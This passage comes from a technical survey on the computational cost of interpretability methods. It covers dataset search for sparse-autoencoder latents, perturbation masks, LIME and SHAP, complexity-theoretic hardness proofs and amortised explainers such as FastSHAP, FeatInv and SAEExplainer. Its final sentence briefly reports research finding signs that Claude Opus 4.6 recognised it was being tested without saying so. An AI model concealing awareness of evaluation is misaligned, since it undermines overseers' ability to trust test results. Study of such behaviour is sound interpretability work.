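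The five-hour corpus pass takes as long as 225 searches of 80 seconds each. For only 20 latents, searching would use less GPU time, at under half an hour. For all 425,984 latents, the corpus pass would take about 0.04 seconds per latent, and searching would take almost 1,900 times as long.

The break-even of 225 is approximate because an A100 is generally faster than an A40. If the same search took 40 seconds on an A100, the break-even would be 450. That could change the answer for someone with 300 latents, but it makes little difference to someone with 20 or 400,000.

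The size of the corpus matters more. In the table, only the time for 24 million tokens was measured. The other times are estimates, based on the assumptions that the time grows in proportion to the number of tokens and that a search still takes 80 seconds.

| Tokens | GPU-hours | Break-even number of latents |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7 million | 1 | 44 |
| 24 million | 5 | 225 |
| 500 million | 104 | 4,700 |
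| 2.3 billion | 479 | 21,600 |

The smallest corpus is the size of Neuronpedia's collection for one autoencoder, and 500 million tokens is the amount Thompson and colleagues searched for their neuron. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also used 2.3 billion tokens. Their method's descriptions from that corpus were the best overall, although those from 24 million tokens remained competitive. With 2.3 billion tokens, the break-even exceeds the number of latents in one layer but is only about 5% of the latents in the whole model.

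The 1,900-fold saving from the corpus pass applies only to finding the examples, which someone still has to interpret. Golimblevskaia and colleagues took 100 examples for each latent, traced which earlier tokens had contributed to the activation, and grouped the examples by the parts of the network involved. This took 8 GPU-hours per 1,000 latents. Studying each latent's effect on the next 15 tokens took another 12. The full analysis therefore takes 20 GPU-hours per 1,000 latents, or 72 seconds per latent, which is almost as long as an ADAPT search. Analysing every latent in the model would take about 8,500 GPU-hours.

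### Why papers disagree about which is cheaper

Zhou and colleagues say dataset search takes a prohibitive amount of computation, because they count a full scan of ImageNet for each latent. Counted this way, search takes 4,252 seconds per latent, compared with 96 for EnergyDPS. That count is reasonable for someone studying one latent, but many latents can share a scan. Dividing one scan among the 100 latents in their comparison gives about 43 seconds each, less than any of the other three methods. By their timings, a single scan takes as long as making one image for each of 89 latents with MACO, 44 with EnergyDPS or 20 with DiffExplainer.

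The operation counts give a general rule for the break-even. Scanning M images takes 2 × parameters × tokens × M operations, and one search takes 4 × parameters × tokens × steps. Dividing the first by the second gives:

break-even number of units = M / (2 × steps × restarts)

The parameters and tokens cancel out of the comparison, so a larger model or a higher resolution increases the compute for both methods without favouring either. Searching becomes more favourable as the dataset grows, and less so with more steps or restarts. For 1.2 million photographs and 1,000 steps, the rule predicts a break-even of 600 units. Zhou and colleagues' times give only 89 for MACO, probably because a scan can use large batches, which use the GPU better. A MACO step may also process several crops of the image, which the rule does not include.

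Cardoso and colleagues also say that dataset search takes a lot of computation, but they agree that it works well for large surveys, where the computation is shared across thousands of latents. They consider it prohibitive for other targets, such as a direction found by another method, a group of latents, or a circuit (a set of connected units that work together). A researcher may study only a few of these, and the targets may not exist yet when someone scans the corpus.

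Saved activations can help with some new targets. For example, a program can find text that activates two latents together by searching the saved values, without running the model again. But it can't calculate the exact activation of a new direction from a list of sparse latents. That requires the layer's original activations, which for Gemma 2 2B are 2,304 numbers per token. Storing them for 24 million tokens at two bytes per number would take about 111 gigabytes per layer, nine times as much as the sparse version, or almost 3 terabytes for all 26 layers.

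## The cost of explaining a single prediction

An explanation of a single prediction serves only one input, unlike a pass over a corpus. The formula for the computation that prototypes require still applies, with predictions in place of units, and a classifier in regular use may make millions of them.

### Searching for a mask

Meaningful Perturbation looks for the smallest part of a photograph whose removal destroys the prediction. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give every pixel a mask value between 0 and 1. A value of 1 leaves the pixel unchanged, and a value of 0 blurs it heavily. Gradient descent then adjusts the mask m to minimise:

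λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f(Φ(x, m))

Here x is the photograph, Φ(x, m) is the partly blurred version, and f is the probability of the class, such as "zebra". The first term measures the total amount of blurring, so the search blurs a region only if this lowers the probability by enough to offset the increase in that term.

Fong and Vedaldi also describe the opposite search, for the smallest part that keeps the probability high on its own:

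λ‖m‖₁ − f(Φ(x, m))

The two searches can give different answers. If a photograph shows two zebras, the first has to blur both, while the second can keep just one.

Like activation maximisation, both searches can exploit quirks of the network. In one test, the mask formed fine swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it added sharp patterns to the sky instead of removing the pole the network had recognised. Such patterns change the label but reveal little about how the network handles ordinary photographs. Fong and Vedaldi therefore use a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values, penalise its total variation, and shift it slightly at random during the search.

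The optimisation runs for 300 steps on each photograph. Including the backward passes, one explanation takes about as much computation as 600 forward passes. Averaging over several random shifts at each step, or trying several values of λ, would multiply this number.

The result is easy to test by blurring the region and running the network again. Fong and Vedaldi did this with a truck's back bumper, which another attribution method had highlighted. The probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850, so the bumper was not evidence for the label.

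### Rate-distortion explanations

A blurred region still contains some information, and the result may depend on the kind of blur. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, fill the removed part with random values instead. They measure how much this changes the output on average:

D(S) = E[½(f(x) − f(y))²]

S is the set of features to keep, and y equals x on those features and is random on the rest. The explanation is the smallest set S for which the distortion D(S) is below a chosen limit. The name comes from data compression, where a shorter description of a signal usually means a larger error in reconstructing it.

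Gradient descent can't choose a set directly, so Macdonald and colleagues give each feature a score s between 0 and 1. They mix the original value with a random value n, and minimise distortion plus a penalty on the total score:

y = s · x + (1 − s) · n

minimise D(s) + λ‖s‖₁

Averaging over random values multiplies the computation by the number of samples. If each step used 64 random versions of the image, a search of 300 steps would need 19,200 forward and backward passes. Macdonald and colleagues avoid sampling by passing a mean and a variance through each layer, treating the activations as normally distributed. If they also treat the neurons in a layer as uncorrelated, this takes roughly twice as many multiplications as an ordinary forward pass. A version that keeps 30 directions of joint variation takes about 31 times as many as an ordinary pass.

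The test of the scores started from a random image and restored the original pixels in order of relevance. On handwritten digits, the distortion fell faster with this method than with seven others, including LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation. On small colour photographs, this method reduced the distortion fastest only while few pixels had been restored. The test covered 50 images from each collection and measured almost the same quantity that the method minimises, which gives the method an advantage.

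*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) extends the method to any differentiable model. It lets the mask act on another representation of the input instead of pixels, and includes experiments on audio and on simulations of urban environments.

### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal whose software has rejected a paper. The editor might explain that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough. The search looks for the smallest such change:

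minimise d(x, y) subject to f(y) ≠ f(x)

For inputs made of yes-or-no features, d(x, y) is the number of features that differ. For images, a search can combine a score for the new class with a penalty on distance, much like the search for a local prototype. Finding a suitable penalty may take several searches. The search also needs a prior, because the smallest change to an image may produce only an adversarial example.

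### LIME and Kernel SHAP

LIME and Kernel SHAP need no gradients, so they also work on a model that someone can only query remotely. For an image, they proceed as follows:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Create many copies with a random selection of superpixels removed.
3. Run every copy through the network.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, that predicts the network's output from which superpixels are present.

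The coefficients of the simple model are the attribution. LIME chooses the model g that minimises:

Σ π(xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²

where xᵢ is a perturbed copy and π gives more weight to copies close to the original. Kernel SHAP uses a different weighting, which makes the coefficients approximate Shapley values, a concept from game theory for dividing a result fairly among contributors.

The computation grows in proportion to the number of copies. Fong and Vedaldi give a figure of 5,000 copies for LIME, compared with 300 steps for their own method. Each of their steps also includes a backward pass, so LIME needs about 8 times as much computation, rather than 17 times.

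The number of forward passes also depends on the number of features. Without an extra penalty, a linear model needs at least as many copies as it has coefficients, so one coefficient per input number would require at least 150,528 forward passes. Superpixels reduce this number but make the explanation less detailed. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026), a study of how explanations can reveal a model's training data, lists 50 superpixels as the default for both methods.

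LIME and SHAP give unreliable explanations when they use too few altered copies of the input. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) applied both methods to four neural networks that detect malware or software vulnerabilities. Repeated explanations of the same input shared less than half of their most relevant features. For a network with up to 520,000 input features, the overlap was 4% for LIME and 0.7% for SHAP.

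Both methods also need some of the perturbed copies to receive the opposite label. For one malware detector, only 31% of the harmless apps had at least 5% of their copies classified as malware. Removing features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious, so the regression had almost no copies with the opposite label to learn from.

### Explanations without a search

Occlusion analysis covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the score falls:

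Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x without patch i)

Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a straight line from a reference input x′, such as a black image, to the actual image:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

Both methods run the network many times, but the patches and the points on the line are fixed in advance, so no run depends on the result of another. All the runs can therefore go into one batch, unlike the steps of an optimisation.

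The number of runs still affects accuracy. For f(x) = x², with x = 3 and a reference of 0, the exact attribution is 9, the whole output. Multiplying the gradient at the start of each of five equal intervals by the interval's width and adding the results gives 7.2. Using 50 intervals gives 8.82.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) runs the network only once. A common variant, LRP-γ, gives positive weights extra influence when a neuron divides its relevance among its inputs:

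R(i←j) = aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σ aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

Here w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. In the earlier example of a neuron that subtracts one activation from another, activations of 4 and 1 received relevances of 4 and −1. With γ = 1, they receive about 3.4 and −0.4, which still add up to 3. The variant shrinks large scores of opposite sign that nearly cancel, which makes the heatmap less noisy.

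Samek and colleagues timed the three methods in 2020 on one GPU, in batches of up to 16 images:

| Method | Explanations per second, VGG-16 | Time for a million images | Explanations per second, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2.4 | 4.8 days | 4.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 5.8 | 2.0 days | 8.7 |
| LRP | 204.1 | 1.4 hours | 188.7 |

The times for a million images follow from the VGG-16 speeds. A newer GPU would shorten all of them, but the large gap between methods comes mostly from the number of passes. Occlusion moved a 32 by 32 pixel patch 16 pixels at a time, which gives 169 positions on a 224 by 224 image. Integrated gradients used five points on each of five lines, which takes 25 forward and 25 backward passes, compared with one of each for LRP.

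Moving the occlusion patch one pixel at a time would require 37,249 forward passes, or about a minute and a half per image at the measured speed. Meaningful Perturbation was not in the comparison, but its 600 or so forward passes would take about three and a half times as long as the occlusion that was measured, or some 17 days for a million images on the same GPU.

### Whether the slower methods are more accurate

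Samek and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing the most relevant pixels first and recording how quickly the score fell. Integrated gradients produced the fastest initial fall, but this was partly misleading because the method had picked the pixels to which the network was most sensitive, and removing them created an adversarial example. With 10% of its pixels removed, a picture of a Greater Swiss Mountain Dog had lost most of its score but still looked almost intact. LRP and occlusion both removed the evidence more steadily, so the far greater computation that occlusion requires brought no clear gain in this test.

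Occlusion also has the advantage of working without access to the network's weights or gradients. LRP needs propagation rules for every type of layer, and it did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, whose structure suits those rules less well.

Warnecke and colleagues found a similar pattern on their four security networks. They measured how far the prediction score fell as they removed the most relevant features, with lower values indicating a better explanation. Integrated gradients averaged 0.43 and LRP 0.45, compared with 0.58 for LIME, 0.60 for plain gradients and 0.82 for SHAP. The two methods based on regression were therefore less accurate than LRP, and in most cases much slower. These are the times per input on a CPU, in milliseconds:

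| Method | Android apps | PDF files | Android bytecode | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 8.1 | 0.0078 | 11 | 0.76 |
| LRP | 8.4 | 0.0017 | 13 | 29 |
| Integrated gradients | 110 | 0.054 | 690 | 400 |
| LIME | 31 | 28 | 740 | 30 |
| SHAP | 9,100 | 430 | 4,500 | 5,000 |

For LIME and SHAP, Warnecke and colleagues timed only the regression. They left out the time for creating the perturbed copies and running them through the network, the part that grows with the size of the model. LIME's apparent speed advantage over integrated gradients on source code may therefore disappear in practice.

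Newer measurements show the same order. Ben Hmida and colleagues tuned 15 explanation methods on small images, using two RTX 4090 GPUs. Saliency maps and most other gradient methods took almost no time, while SHAP and LIME took far longer. The slowest was Anchors, which looks for the smallest set of superpixels that keeps the label the same with a chosen probability, 95% by default. In the slowest case, twenty rounds of tuning took more than 100,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes per round. Each round covered many images and included other calculations, so a single explanation took less time than that.

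### Testing every subset

None of these methods guarantees that its answer is the best one. The obvious way to get that guarantee is to test every subset of features. If an image has 20 superpixels and a forward pass takes a millisecond, testing all 2²⁰ (1,048,576) ways to choose which superpixels to remove takes about 17 minutes. With 50 superpixels, the default in *DeepLeak*, it would take about 36,000 years.

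A cleverer algorithm might avoid most of these tests. Complexity theory studies whether such an algorithm can exist by classifying problems by how the effort of solving them grows with the size of the input. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one seems to take much longer. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time, and most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists.

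### Smallest changes and smallest sufficient sets

Barceló and colleagues classified several explanation problems for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, including finding the smallest counterfactual and finding the smallest sufficient reason. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other features are. In their example of a journal, having more than ten pages and a font below 11 points is a sufficient reason for rejection if the journal rejects every such paper.

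They compared free binary decision diagrams, perceptrons and multilayer networks with ReLU activations. A free binary decision diagram generalises a decision tree and tests each feature at most once on any path. A perceptron is a linear model with a threshold. ReLU activations turn negative values into zero.

| Problem | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a counterfactual with at most k changes? | P | P | NP-complete |
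| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing features give a positive decision? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a problem in coNP, a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is "no". When the question is whether a set of features is sufficient for a decision, that proof is one way of filling in the other features that changes the decision. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that NP-style guessing could solve if it could get answers to other NP problems in a single step, and researchers believe it is larger than NP. Finding the smallest sufficient reason belongs in Σ₂ᵖ because an algorithm has to find the right set, and even checking a proposed set is hard. #P contains counting problems.

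Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a decision tree's prediction is NP-complete, even though decision trees are considered easy to interpret. The same task is easy for a perceptron, because a program can rank the features by how much each one supports the decision and keep the top ones.

A reduction from a graph problem shows why smallest counterfactuals are hard for ReLU networks. Vertex cover asks whether k points in a graph are enough to touch every line, and it is NP-complete. A small network can represent any such graph:

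1. Give the network one input for each point, with 1 meaning that the point is selected.
2. For each line between points u and v, add a hidden neuron that computes max(0, 1 − xᵤ − xᵥ). Its value is 1 if neither point is selected and 0 otherwise.
3. Make the output positive only if all the hidden neurons are 0.

The output is negative when no point is selected, so the smallest counterfactual is the smallest selection that touches every line. In a triangle, selecting one point leaves the opposite line untouched, so the smallest counterfactual selects two. A fast algorithm for finding smallest counterfactuals would therefore also solve vertex cover quickly, and so every problem in NP. The network in this reduction has only one hidden layer, so the difficulty does not depend on depth.

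### Sets that are almost sufficient

A sufficient reason has to work for every possible value of the other features, including combinations that never occur. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, relax this requirement. They call a set S δ-relevant if fixing its features preserves the decision with a probability of at least δ when the others are random:

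P(f(y) = f(x) | y agrees with x on S) ≥ δ

Anchors searches for a set of this kind. With yes-or-no outputs, finding such a set is also the rate-distortion problem, since δ = 0.9 corresponds to a distortion of at most 0.05.

Relaxing the requirement does not make the exact problem easier. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete for ½ ≤ δ < 1. The result applies to Boolean circuits, which ReLU networks of moderate size can represent, with each random feature equally likely to be 0 or 1. PP contains problems of deciding whether more than half of all possibilities meet a condition. NP^PP contains problems of deciding whether a solution exists, where a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time given instant answers to PP problems.

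The two parts of the class correspond to two parts of the task. The first is to estimate the probability for a given set, which sampling does fairly well. About 920 random versions of the input are enough to tell 90% from 80% with less than a 1% chance of error, however many features there are. Only cases very close to the limit need more. Allowing a gap like the one between 80% and 90% reduces the problem to the class NP^BPP, where BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve quickly with a small chance of error.

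The second part, choosing among all the possible sets, remains hard even if the chosen set can be much larger than necessary. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any number between 0 and 1. With 150,528 features and α = 0.1, that factor is about 46,000. Keeping every feature guarantees a factor of d, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee a much better result than that in all cases.

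Macdonald and colleagues prove this by building a classifier whose smallest relevant set is either small or enormous. Suppose δ = 0.9 and a logical formula has 100 variables. The classifier has ten inputs for each variable and treats the variable as true only if all ten are 1. It also has a separate block of a million inputs. It gives a positive decision if the formula is true or if every input in the block is 1. The input to be explained is all 1s.

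Fixing a variable's ten inputs makes the variable true, while leaving them random makes it false with a probability of 1,023 in 1,024. Choosing which inputs to fix is therefore almost the same as choosing which variables are true. If some choice makes the formula true, fixing at most 1,000 inputs preserves the decision with a probability of at least 90%. If no choice does, only the block can produce a positive decision, and leaving even one of its million inputs random halves the probability of that decision. Reliably telling these two cases apart would therefore determine whether the formula can be true, which is an NP-complete problem.

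### Exact Shapley values

The Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution over all the sets of features it could join:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over all sets S without feature i, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S are visible. Suppose the score is 0 with no features visible, 0.6 with only the stripes, 0.2 with only the grass, and 1 with both. The stripes add 0.6 if they come first and 0.8 if they come second, so their value is the average, 0.7. The value of the grass is 0.3. The calculation needs four scores for two features and 2⁵⁰ scores for 50 features.

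The definition of v(S) depends on the SHAP variant. Baseline SHAP replaces the missing features with fixed values. Interventional SHAP averages over random replacements drawn independently of the features in S, and conditional SHAP averages over replacements that are likely given those features. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves hardness results for all three variants, including NP-hardness and coNP-hardness. A problem is hard for a class such as NP if it is at least as difficult as every problem in that class. The results cover models including networks with ReLU or sigmoid activations, recurrent ReLU networks, and tree ensembles such as random forests and XGBoost.

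*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) proves that computing exact SHAP values is #P-hard even for binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, with a single hidden layer. The argument uses the fact that the Shapley values of a prediction add up to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. Suppose a network with ten yes-or-no inputs outputs 1 for the input being explained, and its Shapley values add up to 0.75. The average output must be 0.25, so the network outputs 1 for exactly 256 of the 1,024 possible inputs. If the network encodes a logical formula, those 256 inputs are the formula's solutions, so computing the Shapley values is at least as hard as counting solutions, which is #P-hard.

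Approximation is more promising for Shapley values than for smallest sets. A Shapley value is an average, so a program can estimate it from a random sample of subsets. Wäldchen and colleagues note that efficient approximation algorithms exist in some cases. *Verified SHAP* (2026) instead computes provable bounds on the exact values for neural networks.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

Under the usual assumptions, a hardness proof shows that every fast algorithm fails on some models and inputs. The networks in these proofs encode graphs or formulas, and a network trained on photographs may be easier to explain. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest looking for features of a model that predict the difficulty in practice. Their results also show that a problem's complexity class is an incomplete guide to its difficulty. Counting positive completions is #P-complete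 for perceptrons, but a fast algorithm can approximate the count to any desired accuracy. For ReLU networks, no such algorithm exists under standard assumptions.

The search also takes longer as the explanation gets larger. With 50 superpixels, finding a counterfactual that removes at most three takes about 21,000 forward passes, or 21 seconds at a millisecond each. Allowing up to five removals takes about 40 minutes, and with 1,000 superpixels it takes about 260 years.

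Parameterised complexity studies whether an algorithm's running time can be made to grow rapidly only with k, the size of the explanation. This is possible for vertex cover, where the time is proportional to 2ᵏ times the size of the graph. For counterfactuals, Barceló and colleagues prove that the parameterised difficulty increases with the depth of the network. If a standard hierarchy of complexity classes does not collapse, the problem is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six, provided their weights are not too precise. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to other models and notes that the complexity of most explanation tasks remains poorly understood, despite the many tools in use.

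Researchers can also change the problem by replacing the yes-or-no choice for each feature with a score between 0 and 1. This allows gradient descent, which Meaningful Perturbation and the rate-distortion method use. Macdonald and colleagues present their hardness results as a justification for this change. The search ends at a stationary point, where small changes no longer help, but a much smaller explanation may exist elsewhere.

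Suppose a classifier gives a positive decision if an input has feature A or has both B and C. For an input with all three, the smallest sufficient set is A alone. A network can compute the decision as max(a, b + c − 1, 0), where a, b and c are the scores of the three features and a score of zero removes a feature. With λ = 0.1 and starting scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the output depends only on b and c. Gradient descent raises these two and lowers a to zero, because a adds to the penalty without affecting the output. It stops at an objective of 0.195, while keeping only A would give 0.095. The resulting explanation includes two features when one is enough, and nothing in the search shows that a better answer exists.

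## Ways to lower the cost, and what they give up

Researchers can train a network to produce explanations directly instead of running a new search for every unit or prediction. They can also shorten each search, or run searches only for the units and predictions that matter most.

### Training an explainer once

An amortised explainer takes an input and returns its explanation in one forward pass. Training it is slow, but it can then be reused for every later explanation. FastSHAP, a 2022 method, does this for Shapley values. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) describe how FastSHAP works and compare it with nine other attribution methods on medical data.

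Training has two stages. The first produces a surrogate, a version of the classifier that learns to make predictions when random features are missing. The original classifier has never seen such inputs, so its output for them may be unreliable. In the second stage, the explainer learns to minimise the average of:

(p(y | xₛ) − F(y) − Σ φᵢ(x, y))²

Here x is a training input, y is a class and s is a random set of features. The surrogate gives the class probability p(y | xₛ) when only the features in s are visible, and F(y) when none are. φᵢ(x, y) is the explainer's score for feature i, and the sum runs over the visible features. The scores of the visible features should therefore add up to the change in probability they cause. The scores of all the features must also add up to the change caused by the complete input.

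In the earlier zebra example, the score was 0.6 with only the stripes, 0.2 with only the grass, and 1 with both. Two values that add up to 1 cannot match both 0.6 and 0.2. Of all such pairs, the Shapley values, 0.7 and 0.3, have the smallest total squared error, 0.02, because each is off by 0.1. Values of 0.6 and 0.4 match the stripes exactly but are off by 0.2 for the grass, which gives a total of 0.04.

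With more features, the answer depends on how often each subset appears in training. FastSHAP samples a subset of k out of d features with a probability proportional to:

(d − 1) / (C(d, k) · k · (d − k))

C(d, k) is the number of subsets of size k. With this weighting, the scores with the smallest average error are the Shapley values, so training requires no examples of correct explanations. For 50 superpixels, subsets of one superpixel come up about 13 times as often as subsets of 25.

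Kernel SHAP minimises the same kind of error, but separately for each input. Jethani and colleagues tried between 512 and 8,192 subsets per explanation for SHAP, and between 1 and 16 subsets per input in each training step for FastSHAP. FastSHAP can use so few because what it learns from one input carries over to similar ones.

### When training pays off

Jethani and colleagues timed both methods on heart recordings, photographs of the retina and hospital discharge notes. The last row follows from their times.

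| | Heart recordings | Retinal images | Hospital notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs explained | 2,163 | 2,500 | 3,063 |
| SHAP (minutes) | 143 | 6,389 | 1,343 |
| FastSHAP, after training (minutes) | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| FastSHAP training (minutes) | 55 | 3,597 | 2,039 |
| Explanations needed to recover the training time | 830 | 1,410 | 4,650 |

SHAP took about 4 seconds to explain each heart recording, while FastSHAP, once trained, explained all 2,163 in under a second. For the hospital notes, training FastSHAP took longer than running SHAP on the whole test set. Jethani and colleagues do not say whether these training times include training the surrogate, which took 17 minutes for the heart recordings. If the surrogate's time is not included, the number of heart recordings needed before FastSHAP is faster overall rises to about 1,080. Jethani and colleagues also tried five settings for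 the explainer, each of which requires its own training run.

To compare accuracy, Jethani and colleagues gave the surrogate only the highest-scoring features and averaged its log-probability for the correct class over different numbers of features. Values closer to zero are better. On the heart recordings, FastSHAP scored −0.088 and SHAP −0.097, a difference within the margin of error. On the retinal images, FastSHAP was clearly worse, at −1.85 against −1.60 for SHAP. Both scores are poor, since giving equal probability to all five grades of eye disease would score −1.61. FastSHAP was also slightly worse on the hospital notes, where they report that it overfitted the training data.

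Amortisation can sometimes improve the explanations. Jethani and colleagues also built a version of FastSHAP that values features by how close they keep all the class probabilities to the original prediction. It scored −1.40 on the retinal images, the best of all ten methods, compared with −1.60 for solving the same problem separately for each image. Learning from many images may have smoothed out errors in the individual estimates.

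Some amortised methods, such as L2X and INVASE, train the explainer and the surrogate together, so the choice of visible features can become a code for the class. For example, the explainer could select a pixel on the left for every zebra and one on the right for every horse. The surrogate could then learn the class from the pixel's position, whatever the pixel shows. FastSHAP avoids this problem by training the surrogate first, on random subsets.

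FastSHAP still relies on two extra networks that people cannot read directly. The surrogates classified complete inputs about as well as the original classifiers, but this does not show that they use the same features. FastSHAP may also give an unfamiliar input wrong scores that look normal, because it computes them without testing that input's features. Someone can check an important explanation by hiding the highest-scoring features and running the classifier again, which takes one more forward pass.

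### From feature maps to images

*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) amortises a different search, for an image that produces a given set of activations. It uses the feature map from the last layer that still records positions in an image classifier. For ResNet-50, this map has 2,048 channels of 7 by 7 values.

FeatInv keeps the weights of MiniSD, a small text-to-image diffusion model, fixed and adds trainable copies of some of its blocks. These copies receive the feature map, enlarged to the resolution the diffusion model uses, and add their output to that of the original blocks. Neukirch and colleagues trained the copies on ImageNet with the usual diffusion task of predicting the noise in an image. The trained model can produce several images from one feature map by starting from different noise.

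They reconstructed 10,000 ImageNet photographs for each of three classifiers. Cosine similarity compares the reconstruction's activations with the original feature map, and is 1 when they point in the same direction. The next column shows how often the classifier's top prediction was the same for the reconstruction and the photograph. The second-to-last column gives a baseline in which MiniSD received only the name of a class and its broader category. The last column gives FID, a realism score where lower is better.

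| Classifier | Cosine similarity | Same first choice (%) | Correct class from the name alone (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 63 | 68 | 12.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76 | 71 | 7.1 |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81 | 72 | 11.6 |

The similarity scores show that the feature maps influenced the images. They fell to between 0.09 and 0.18 when Neukirch and colleagues averaged each channel over all positions before training. The classifier's first choice is weaker evidence, because a clear picture of the right object can get the expected label without showing what is particular to ResNet-50. ResNet-50 recognised images made from a class name slightly more often than images FeatInv reconstructed from ResNet-50's own feature maps. It also gave the expected label to 77% of the images reconstructed from SwinV2's maps, compared with 63% of those from its own.

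Training took 45 to 60 hours on two GPUs, or 90 to 120 GPU-hours. Generating the 10,000 test images took about 12 hours on one GPU, or 4.3 seconds each. If a separate search took a minute per image on the same GPU, training a model and generating images with it would use less total GPU time than searching after about 5,800 to 7,800 images. Every classifier and layer needs its own trained model, so comparing ten layers would require training ten models.

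FeatInv can also show what a concept looks like. Neukirch and colleagues scaled one concept's contribution to a feature map down to 25%, generated images from the original and altered maps using the same starting noise, and displayed the differences. For photographs of indigo buntings (small blue birds), the three concepts they tested corresponded to the sky or background, the bird's head and breast, and the branches and leaves.

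With FeatInv, strengthening a concept worked less well than weakening it. Neukirch and colleagues suspect that a strengthened feature map contains larger values than any in the training data. This is a serious limitation for prototypes, which usually require activations near or above the strongest in real data. FeatInv also changed the style of artistic pictures unlike those in ImageNet, while mostly preserving their content. An image search can try to correct such mismatches by running the classifier repeatedly, but FeatInv does not run it while generating the image.

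### From latents to descriptions

For language models, an amortised explainer can describe a latent in words instead of searching for a prompt. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained language models to do this from the latent's direction alone. The explainer receives a fixed instruction with a placeholder token. After the second layer, the program adds the latent's direction v to the activation h at that position:

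h′ = h + (‖h‖ / ‖v‖) · v

The factor gives the added direction the same length as the existing activation. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Train the explainer to reproduce descriptions from Neuronpedia.
2. Have it write six candidate descriptions for each of several thousand other latents.
3. Have another language model write four short texts for each candidate, and record the latent's highest activation on them.
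4. Train the explainer to prefer the candidate with the highest activation over one that scored clearly lower.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the improved explainer.

He and colleagues tested the explainers on 300 unseen latents in each of six layers, two from each of three models. A language model wrote ten sentences from each description, and a sentence passed if it activated the latent to at least half its recorded maximum. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, 46% of the sentences from SAEExplainer's descriptions passed, compared with 21% for Neuronpedia's default descriptions and 40% for its descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.5. SAEExplainer had the highest pass rate in all six layers.

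This resembles the explainer's training objective, so the test with people is more convincing. Three people each read descriptions of 50 latents and, for each one, chose which of two similar texts activated it. They were right 87% of the time with SAEExplainer's descriptions, 81% with Claude's and 62% with Neuronpedia's defaults, where guessing would give 50%.

For Gemma 2 9B, the whole procedure takes about 9 to 11 hours on one A100. He and colleagues trained on 15,000 of the 16,384 latents in layer 20, so the training time comes to 23 to 29 seconds for each of the 1,384 new latents that remained. The saving is larger for Gemma 2 27B, where they trained on 30,000 of the 131,072 latents in one layer. SAEExplainer still requires examples collected from a corpus, because its first stage depends on Neuronpedia's descriptions.

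Rewarding descriptions for high activation can make them too narrow. SAEExplainer's description of one latent mentioned the Dart programming language and several of its terms. A text written from that description reached an activation of 135.5, above the latent's recorded maximum of 80.6. This shows that the description includes a strong trigger, but the latent may also respond to other things. When He and colleagues raised the number of candidates from two to ten, more sentences passed the activation test, but the descriptions became worse at identifying the latent's effect on the model's output. In one layer of Gemma 2 27B, a language model used the descriptions to choose which of three texts was produced by strengthening the latent described. It was right 38% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

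Other amortised methods read the activations produced by a particular text instead of describing a latent in general. The J++ lens (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*) uses gradients from many texts to fit one linear map per layer. Each later reading is a matrix multiplication, but the same map is applied to every input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a language model to describe activations in words, which makes the readings more expressive. The training does not directly reward faithfulness, so the researchers used other methods to check important findings, including signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested without saying so.

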